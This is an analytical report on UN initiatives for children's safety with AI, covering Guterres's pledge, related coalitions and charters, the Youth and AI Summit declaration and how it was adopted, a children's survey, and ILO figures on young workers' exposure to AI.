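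Guterres addressed his rule to companies, which can build the connection to a helpline but can't count on anyone answering unless a government or donor pays the counsellors. In the Joint Statement, UN bodies asked states to provide psychology and social work services for child victims of violence, with staff who understand AI.

### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 so that governments could discuss civilian AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, makes clear that the Dialogue is not a treaty negotiation. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and UNESCO coordinate the joint secretariat. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

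The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess research without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel presented its first report in Geneva and plans a fuller one for 2027.

According to Reuters, the panel found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but developing countries lag behind. UNICEF quotes the panel's finding that children "face amplified versions of general risks". If that is right, many of the rules that would help children most would apply to all users, with extra protection for children.

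The panel also stressed child rights impact assessments and existing human rights duties on safety by design, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. One panel member, Sonia Livingstone, directs a research centre that 5Rights runs with the London School of Economics, so the panel's finding isn't wholly independent support for the charity's campaign, though the link doesn't discredit it.

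### The Joint Statement, the campaign and the coalition

Guterres was building on earlier demands. In the Joint Statement, ITU, UNICEF, the UN child rights committee and other bodies asked states to assess AI's risks to children, publish the results in language that children understand, and offer children confidential ways to report harm. They asked companies for regular audits, impact assessments and tests. One signatory, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, brings together national parliaments, which decide whether such advice becomes law. Its secretary general, Martin Chungong, said at the signing ceremony that no government, agency or sector could meet the challenge alone (IPU (2026)).

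Guterres's pledge goes further than the statement on independent oversight. The statement's recommendations have companies carry out the audits and tests themselves, and explicitly mention independent oversight only for data protection. Guterres wants independent oversight of safety too, and no release without it. 5Rights, however, says he echoed the statement's call for independent safety testing and oversight before AI reaches children.

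The campaigners want governments to make this compulsory. Before the Geneva meeting, 5Rights coordinated a joint statement with ten measures. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) lists the main ones:

- companies prove that systems affecting children are safe before putting them on the market;
- companies face meaningful penalties when their products contribute to violations of children's rights;
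- governments ban manipulative design that exploits children's vulnerabilities;
- companies stop exploiting children's images, voices, school records and behavioural data commercially.

Save the Children counted more than 50 supporting organisations and experts in early July, and 5Rights later counted more than 120. In their statement, the campaigners objected that companies routinely collect children's personal data and use it to train AI, often treating children's voices and images as commercial assets (5Rights, 2026). The pledge doesn't mention personal data, so a company could follow all three rules and still train a model on children's conversations.

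The campaigners say their measures put existing commitments into effect and add no new obligations. This fairly describes the aims, since states that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child have already promised to protect children from exploitation. The claim is less convincing for certification before sale, which the Convention doesn't require and which would be a new legal duty with new costs for most AI companies.

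On 7 July, France, Spain and UNICEF launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. UN News listed 17 member countries. Nine are in the EU: France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, Luxembourg and the Czech Republic. The other eight are Brazil, Canada, El Salvador, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Morocco and South Korea. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists Sweden among the 17 and reports support from the European Union. Six UN bodies are founding members, including the department behind the August brief.

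The United States and China are not on the list, although they have 90 per cent of the computing power that the panel counted. Members promised to develop practical guidance, exchange evidence and help governments carry out their commitments. They did not promise to pass any particular law, and the coalition cannot compel a government to act.

### What companies and governments have signed since July

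As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly endorsed the AI Child Safety Pledge by name, though several have signed other texts with similar titles.

On 22 September the leaders of France, Spain, Kenya and Australia chaired a high-level meeting on children and AI at the UN in New York. According to the Spanish news agency EFE, they called for urgent international limits and warned against taking a decade to legislate, as governments had with social media (ABC Color, *Macron, Sánchez y Albanese piden regular IA para niños*, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the meeting that "voluntary commitments are not enough", UN News reported. He wanted companies to assess human rights risks before release, under independent oversight. The meeting raised the issue's profile but apparently produced no agreed declaration. The coalition still had 17 countries.

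The Paris Peace Forum on 9 and 10 November produced more, including the coalition's Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children. The charter has sections on shared principles, independent research and evaluation methods (Élysée, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus*, 2026). OpenAI signed it and gave $2 million to the coalition's research network. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the researchers keep control over their conclusions and will publish negative and inconclusive results too. The network could develop the tests that Guterres's pledge needs, but funding research is a much smaller commitment than keeping a product away from children until it passes them.

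The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates was among dozens of countries to sign a French declaration. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reported that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted to ban AI wherever it threatens children. Such a ban would need to define "threatens", because almost any general-purpose chatbot can harm a child in some conversation.

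Other recent promises concern AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms to shut systems down, but the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked force (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In early December, several large developers agreed to ten British-brokered principles for "responsible development" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

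| Text | Main subject | Known supporters |
|---|---|---|
| AI Child Safety Pledge, July | Children | No company or government known |
| Coalition for Children's Rights, July | Children | 17 countries, with EU support, and six UN bodies |
| Paris charter on safer AI for children, November | Children | OpenAI and others |
| Paris Call for AI Safety, November | AI safety in general | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and others |
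| Dumfries House Principles, December | Responsible AI development | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |

### A treaty, common tests or similar laws

"Global rules" could mean at least three things, one of which is a treaty. A treaty would have the most legal force, but it would be slow. Poland proposed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1978, and the General Assembly adopted it eleven years later. A treaty with detailed rules on today's chatbots might be out of date before it entered into force.

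A suitable treaty already exists for sexual images. The 2000 optional protocol to the Convention requires states to criminalise producing and distributing child pornography. It defines child pornography as a representation "by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity, which is broad enough to include many AI-made images. The United States ratified the protocol in 2002, although it never joined the Convention. Governments that want to act on this part of the pledge could start by enforcing the protocol if they have already accepted it.

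Common test methods would be more modest. Laboratories in different countries would run the same tests and accept one another's results, but each government would decide what score a product needs. Chemical regulators have worked similarly since 1981 under an agreement in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A company can test a chemical once, using agreed methods, and submit the data in every participating country.

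The same approach could work for the pledge's testing rule, and some companies favour shared standards. In June OpenAI proposed an international institute for youth AI safety (*Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, 2026). Such an institute would need funding and staff from outside the companies whose products it tests. It would also have to test in many languages, because a chatbot that recognises distress in English may miss it in Swahili.

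The third possibility is similar national laws, where governments agree on principles and each passes its own version. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, took a step toward this when its digital ministers agreed on their first common principles for protecting children online, including from risks linked to AI chatbots (Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*). This approach is quicker than a treaty and lets each country use its own courts and regulators. But the laws can diverge in their details, as the rules on companion chatbots in China and California already have.

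Guterres seems to want more than matching laws. In September he called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. In Barbados on 23 November he asked states to develop it within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework and the pledge.

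Common test methods look like the most useful starting point for the pledge. They don't require governments to agree on how much risk to accept, and a country that later passes a law can use them straight away.

### The case for common rules

AI products cross borders easily, and the same model may answer a child in Lyon and another in Nairobi. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments describe the opportunities and risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

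Small countries would gain the most from sharing the work. A ministry with five technical staff can't examine every new chatbot, but it could read a reliable result from a laboratory elsewhere. Common methods could help small companies too. Guterres said in Geneva that incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. Suppose a developer in Kenya sells a maths tutor in 20 countries, and each requires its own $50,000 safety test. The total is $1 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but which could put the Kenyan company out of business. If all 20 countries accepted one test, the company would pay $50,000.

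"No one" is an exaggeration, because Brazil's law can protect Brazilian children whatever other countries do. A company may also offer one country's safeguards everywhere because running several versions is expensive. Common rules would extend protection to children whose governments can't negotiate with a large AI company on their own.

### Objections and the American position

The United States is the most important opponent of global rules. At the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A week later, technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House to "self-police" (Euronews, *AI executives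 sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI but supports some protections for children. Trump's order against state AI laws asked Congress to leave state child safety laws in place. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. An American company could therefore adopt the pledge without opposing its government's stated aims. The outside auditors might provide some of the independent oversight if their work included child safety tests.

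Other governments have a different worry about sovereignty. Poorer states could end up with rules that rich states wrote and that only rich companies can afford to meet. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Macron told the General Assembly that countries should build the capacity to audit models instead of relying on a few private companies. Shared tests would address part of this concern if poorer countries help design them and get access to the laboratories and computers. To that end, participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of computing power.

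Governments can also use child safety rules to censor speech. In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda" about "non-traditional sexual relations" among minors, officially to protect them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that this violated freedom of expression. If a global rule told chatbots to withhold "harmful" content and let each government define harm, a gay teenager in some countries could lose their only source of honest answers. The Joint Statement tries to prevent this by saying that any restriction must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and must not keep children from information suitable for their age. The pledge has no such clause and should have one, although its rules on sexual images and crisis support are narrow enough to threaten speech less than a general duty to remove harmful material would.

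Critics of regulation also fear that compulsory tests would slow useful products, such as tutors and tools for disabled children. Guterres replied in Geneva that "innovation needs guardrails", and that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust because their makers had to answer for failures. The comparison with medicine doesn't help his case, because a new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients, and few parents or teachers would wait that long for a better maths tutor. Aviation is a closer model, because countries build on shared standards and investigators publish what they learn from accidents. Requirements should also depend on the product, since a spelling app that can only mark words right or wrong doesn't need the same tests as a companion chatbot that stores what a child confides in it.

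The objection about weak enforcement is the hardest to answer. A voluntary pledge attracts companies that already intend to behave well, and the others can ignore it. Its supporters can reply that a public promise may have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers, and states accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its products. A company that signed the pledge, advertised that it had, and then released an untested chatbot to teenagers could face the same accusation. But a court would need to know what the company had promised, and phrases such as "child-specific safety testing" are too vague for that. School systems could also buy only from companies that had signed.

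## The youth declaration presented in New York

On 12 August 2026, International Youth Day, more than 600 people met at UN headquarters for the Youth and AI Summit. At the end, young people approved a Youth-led Declaration on AI Policy and Governance, five weeks after Guterres proposed his pledge. The International Organization of Youth (IOY) ran the event. The Bahamas' mission to the UN sponsored it, Dominica's helped to organise it, and Pakistan and Tonga also took part.

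In his message for the day, Guterres called for working with young people as equal partners and giving them "a greater role in decision-making processes", according to the sustainable development institute IISD (2026). Therefore, both how the summit produced its declaration and what the declaration says matter.

### How the room approved the text

The best record is a pair of software-generated transcripts, which the UN does not treat as official. The United Nations' *Youth and AI Summit, in commemoration of International Youth Day 2026* (2026) covers the morning. A second United Nations transcript covers the afternoon, including the reading of the declaration, but its wording is unreliable in places. For example, Article 1 gives young people a "permanency" in AI governance, presumably a mishearing of "permanent seat".

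During the last panel, Ali Mustafa, IOY's founder, said a team was adding speakers' points to the declaration as they spoke. When the speeches ended, he invited some of the young people onto the stage and read out what he called the first draft. He said it drew on the day's discussion and on three weeks of consultation with young people around the world. After each of the eleven articles, he asked whether the room agreed, and people raised their hands. He did not invite amendments, objections or abstentions, and the transcript has no count of hands. He then announced that "this assembly of young people" had adopted the text.

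### The eleven articles

The articles run to only 500 or 600 words in total, and most of them cover AI in general.

| Subject | Article | What should happen | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | Youth representatives get full voting rights and a say from the early stages of policy | National and international bodies responsible for AI policy |
| Access and skills | 2 | Underserved communities get electricity, internet connections and devices; AI tools and education become affordable | Governments and international partners |
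| | 3 | Public education covers AI at every level, in plain language for all ages | Not named |
| | 10 | AI supports underrepresented languages and reflects local cultures | Governments and technology companies |
| Rights and control | 4 | People control their own data; preparation starts for quantum computers that could break today's encryption | Governments |
| | 5 | People learn when and how AI shaped a decision about them; those responsible answer for harm | Governments, companies, developers and operators |
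| | 6 | AI in health care, education, employment and finance undergoes regular checks for bias, with redress for those harmed | Not named |
| | 7 | A qualified person can inspect, override or switch off AI in critical infrastructure | Not named |
| Work and environment | 8 | Assessments of the effect on jobs come before high-impact systems; workers get help to adapt | Governments |
| | 9 | Data centres' energy use, water use and local effects become the operator's responsibility, with public disclosure | Companies that run AI infrastructure |
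| Safety | 11 | Protection from exploitation, manipulation and mental health risks becomes a condition of operating | AI platforms |

Article 1 is the most ambitious. Only states vote in the General Assembly, so giving young people a vote there would mean amending the UN Charter. Giving them a vote on a national AI council would be much easier, because a government can usually change the council's rules. There is a precedent in the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, where youth representatives and government officials have jointly set the priorities of its youth programme for decades.

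If a university used software to sort scholarship applications and the software rejected a 19-year-old from a poor district, she would learn under Article 5 that software had helped make the decision and how it reached its result. Under Article 6, auditors would check whether the software rejected applicants from districts like hers unusually often, and she could challenge the decision. European data protection law already provides some of these protections, but many countries have nothing similar.

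The articles on access do not fully cover girls who are barred from school. Ahmad Sabaoun, a speaker who used to work for Afghanistan's foreign ministry, had asked whether the declaration would reach them. Lamar Zala, whose charity teaches Afghan girls online, described families in which two or three sisters share one smartphone for their lessons. Article 2 could bring such a family a second phone, but Article 3 relies on public education to teach people about AI, and these girls are shut out of secondary schools and universities.

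### How the declaration compares with the brief

Article 11 is the only article devoted to the safety of children and young people. Like the August brief, it favours safety by design. Platforms would have to protect young users as "a condition of their operation", which goes further than asking for safer default settings because a platform without the protection could not operate. The requirement is similar to the testing rule in Guterres's pledge, and just as vague about how it would work.

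The article also treats "children and young people" as one group. Because many young people are adults, whoever turns Article 11 into law would have to decide which protections apply to the whole group and which only to children. The drafters took no position on age limits.

The two texts also overlap on education and on young people's role in policy, though the UN department asked for places on advisory bodies and the declaration's drafters want votes. Otherwise they differ widely. None of the declaration's eleven articles covers advertising, the ranking of feeds, loot boxes, journalism or researchers' access to data. More surprisingly, none deals directly with false information, the brief's own field. Articles 3 and 11 use the word "manipulation", but the drafters did not ask for labels on AI-made pictures or support for reliable news.

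The texts probably differ in scope because IOY had invited people to discuss AI governance in general. Its consultations began before the brief came out, so where the texts agree, the young people probably reached their view independently of the department.

### A declaration, a standard and a law

The UN News headline about launching "new AI standards" blurs the differences between declarations, technical standards and laws. A declaration records what a group of people want. A technical standard specifies how to build or test something in enough detail that two laboratories should get the same result. A law creates duties and usually penalties.

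Article 11 of the declaration demands protection against manipulation in general terms. To turn that demand into a standard, engineers would first have to define manipulation, for instance as a chatbot's use of guilt to stop a user from leaving. They would then specify how many conversations to test in which a user says goodbye, in which languages, and how many manipulative replies a product may give before it fails. A legislature could then require companies to meet the standard and fine those that did not.

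Companies can usually ignore a standard until a law or a contract requires it, but some standards carry legal weight in other ways. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows officially recognised standards is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. There are also standards for children's products, including one on designing digital services to suit users' ages, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021.

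Stan Smith, the Bahamas' ambassador to the UN, advised participants to organise a group and write their own standards for new technologies, in addition to the declaration they were finishing that day. He also told them to study how companies make money from AI and where its components come from, because they could not write good standards without knowing this. The advice was sound but hard to follow. Committees can spend years on one standard, and many of their members have employers who pay them to attend. A student group might do better to start with a single test, such as the one for goodbyes, and offer it to an existing committee.

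Smith also warned about consensus. The week before, he had led talks on a UN text about Indigenous peoples. Diplomats agreed on much of it on Wednesday, and on Friday "they ripped it to shreds". One told him privately that they were there only to represent their country's position. The summit's participants had approved general principles without this kind of bargaining. If a government proposed the declaration as a General Assembly resolution, the other 192 member states could demand changes to any line.

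CADE's *Youth delegates present AI governance declaration at the UN* makes clear that neither the UN nor its member states have adopted the text. It is easy to mistake the declaration for a UN decision because Mustafa called it a "resolution" and used the word "adopt", as the General Assembly does for its own decisions. JURIST's *UN youth advocates convene to discuss AI policies* reported that the declaration "will direct" the Global Digital Compact, whereas CADE reported only that the organisers intend to bring it into UN discussions.

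Mustafa planned to give the text to the Bahamas' mission and try to bring it to the General Assembly. After the summit, IISD said the full text was forthcoming. As of early December, no final version appears to be public, and no government appears to have formally proposed it. Its best opportunity may be the Global Dialogue's second meeting in 2027. Zan Northcott, an adviser at the United Arab Emirates' mission, urged participants to seek attention for it there. The General Assembly is also due to review the Compact in the session that starts in September 2027.

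### Whether the participation was meaningful

In a consultation, adults ask young people for their views and then decide by themselves. This can be honest and useful, especially if the adults explain what they did with the answers. Tokenism gives young people the appearance of a voice but no real influence, as when a company puts a teenager on stage to praise a finished product. Participation is meaningful if young people join early enough, and with enough information and power, to change the result.

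Felipe Paullier, who heads the UN Youth Office, told the summit that young people should help set priorities from the start. He had seen few of them in the rooms at the Geneva dialogue in July. Sarang Chun, a high school student from New York, proposed judging youth participation by asking "did anything change because they were there?"

The psychologist Roger Hart drew up the best-known scale, an eight-rung ladder, for UNICEF in 1992. On the bottom three rungs, which he called manipulation, decoration and tokenism, children do not really participate. Consultation is the fifth rung, and on the top rung children start a project and share decisions with adults. The ladder is easy to use, but it gives an event a single grade, even if it was good in some ways and poor in others.

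Laura Lundy, a children's rights scholar in Belfast, suggested a more detailed test in 2007, based on the right to be heard in Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Children need a safe opportunity to form and express views (space), help in expressing them (voice), a listener with the power to act (audience), and a response that takes their views seriously (influence). Article 12 covers only under-18s, but the four conditions also work for young adults.

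The summit did fairly well on space. Participants ranged from middle school pupils to graduate students, according to Brahma Kumaris' *International Day of Youth*, and at least two floor speakers were 12. But all the floor speakers spoke in person, which favoured people who lived near New York or could afford to travel. Many came from local schools and universities. IOY does not appear to have published a breakdown by age or country.

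Only about 45 people spoke from the floor, roughly one in 13 of those present, and a few of them were well above youth age. In the morning, each speaker's microphone switched off after two minutes. Meena Khalil, a trainee counsellor, ran out of time just as she began to say what she hoped the declaration would include.

The audience was more senior at the start than at the end. Ambassadors and senior UN officials spoke in the morning, but Mustafa began reading the articles before the ambassador he was waiting for arrived. Nobody from a large AI developer spoke, although companies would have to carry out much of the declaration.

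The speakers' influence on the declaration is harder to judge. Aaliya Khateja, a master's student, asked that morning for new encryption before quantum computers can break the old kind, and that risk appears in Article 4. Mohammed Abu Zaytoon, a Palestinian speaker, wanted AI phased in gradually where it could do the most damage to jobs, and Article 8 begins with a similar idea. But either point may already have been in the draft, and nobody outside IOY can tell without the earlier version. A translator and a record company executive spent much of one panel defending artists' copyright and pay, which none of the articles mentions. The final floor speaker finished just before the reading, when the text was already written.

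Most participants were therefore around the consultation rung of Hart's ladder. They gave opinions and approved the result, but IOY's team chose the words, even though Mustafa had promised a declaration "drafted by you, owned by you". Six hundred people can't edit a document together in one afternoon, but IOY could have sent out a draft a week earlier, invited written amendments and explained which ones it rejected. It could still do this before publishing a final version.

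Governments have other ways to involve young people. A speaker from the UN Development Programme said that after the 2024 protests in Kenya, her agency and the government worked on a WhatsApp chatbot and an online forum that fed young people's views into policy and legislation. In 2025 a regional youth meeting asked for permanent youth councils in UN internet processes and long-term funding for youth-led research, according to CADE's *Asia Pacific Youth IGF issues 2025 Declaration on Meaningful Youth Participation*. Lasting roles would let young people find out what happened to their advice and object if officials ignored it.

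### Speakers who opposed heavy restrictions

The show of hands also left out some disagreement. Yael Potter, the 17-year-old founder of an educational platform about AI, opposed heavy restrictions on its development. She said she had met students as young as 14 who had become financially independent by building businesses with AI. She preferred spreading access and retraining workers. Omar Al-Qurashi, a student who spoke for Oman, said the talk of limits reminded him of his parents' early fears about the internet, and he thought it unhealthy to restrict a technology at such an early stage. Zoya Fateh Mohammad, a doctoral student from Pakistan, accepted rules against genuine harms but did not want them to limit innovation unnecessarily.

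Al-Qurashi's comparison supports both sides. Strict early rules might well have prevented useful parts of the internet, but governments left social media companies largely free to design their products for attention, and regulators are now trying to undo some of the results. Potter's case for retraining fits with Article 8, which calls for funding to help workers adapt, but her objection to heavy restrictions is harder to reconcile with compulsory assessments before companies can deploy a system. Mustafa never asked who disagreed, so nobody knows how many people shared her view.

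### What children told a separate survey

The summit mixed children with adults, so it is a poor guide to what children in particular want. Earlier in 2026, the UN human rights office and several children's organisations surveyed 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries for 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026). Thirteen children and young people helped shape the survey and discussed the results in two focus groups. All the questions were multiple choice, partly to protect the children's privacy.

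Fake information was the children's most common worry, chosen by 68 per cent, followed by losing the ability to think critically, at 42 per cent. Asked what AI should never be allowed to do, 60 per cent chose making fake images or videos of people, 53 per cent chose designs that manipulate children or make them addicted, and 53 per cent chose collecting private information. They could choose several answers. The youth declaration does not mention fake information, but the children and the summit's participants agreed about manipulation and privacy.

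Half of the children said AI companies were responsible for making AI safe, 41 per cent said parents and families, 37 per cent said governments, and only 22 per cent said children themselves. This fits the UN department's view that changing the product matters more than children's self-control. Still, more than half of the children liked AI because it helped them learn, and 17 per cent said it made them feel supported or heard.

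These percentages describe only the children who answered. The organisers invited children to take part and reached an average of 23 per country. Children who answer a survey from a rights organisation may be more worried about AI than most, and more responses would not solve this problem. A poll behind UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* drew nearly 54,000 responses from 184 countries, but it ran on a messaging service that people choose to join. By contrast, UNICEF Innocenti (2026) used household surveys designed to represent each of ten countries.

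Campaigners nevertheless used the survey to make broad claims. After the Geneva meeting, 5Rights reported that "most children" say AI should never be manipulative by design. The figure was 53 per cent of respondents. Actual opposition could be higher, since children who ticked other items on the list may dislike manipulation just as much.

Volker Türk presented the findings in New York on 22 September. According to UN News, he said that children should be full rights-holders in how companies build and use AI, and that the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to AI as it does to everything else. The survey can support his argument that adults should ask children first, because even an imperfect sample can reveal concerns that officials have missed. Governments would need better samples to set priorities, since the survey can't establish how common those concerns are.

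### What it means for a job to be exposed to AI

Work came up repeatedly at the summit. A new report from the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that 6.1 per cent of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the occupations most exposed to AI. Many of these are the clerical, administrative and service jobs in which young people have traditionally started out, according to HRD's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*.

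Researchers typically measure an occupation's exposure to AI by listing its tasks and estimating how many of them AI could perform. This does not show what employers will do. For example, AI might handle the bookings and letters of a 22-year-old clinic receptionist who also calms anxious patients. The clinic could then dismiss her, give her more time with patients, or keep her but hire nobody when a colleague leaves. Her job is equally exposed in all three cases. The outcome depends on what the software costs, how well it works, what the law allows, and whether the clinic has more patients than it can see.

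The ILO also calculated that if 10 per cent of the exposed jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young workers would be affected. This implies about 56 million exposed jobs, out of roughly 920 million held by young people. The 10 per cent is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast. JURIST shortened the ILO's sentence so that all 5.6 million appeared to face unemployment. The full version in HRD adds that some would change jobs or leave the labour force, and that most live in high-income countries.

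*Joblessness among the youth edges higher* (The Star, 2026) reports that 67 million people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in 2025, a rate of 12.4 per cent, up from 12.3 per cent in 2023. The 5.6 million should not simply be added to this total, because the age groups differ and the ILO attributed the rise to weak growth, political tensions and slow job creation, with AI as a possible further pressure.

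Evidence on employment is mixed. Northcott told the summit that the UN's scientific panel had found that employment fell by roughly 15 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in fields exposed to AI, but had found almost no effect in Denmark. He took this to mean that government policy can prevent job losses, and pointed to Denmark's retraining programmes and support for people who lose their jobs. That may be right, but Danish employers may also have used AI differently, or the economies may have differed in other ways.

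The ILO's 6.1 per cent could also understate the problem for people who have never had a job, because it covers only jobs young people already hold. If the clinic stops hiring junior receptionists, no current worker loses a job, but a school leaver has one fewer place to apply. The job assessments in Article 8 would therefore need to track how many beginners employers hire, as well as how many workers they dismiss.
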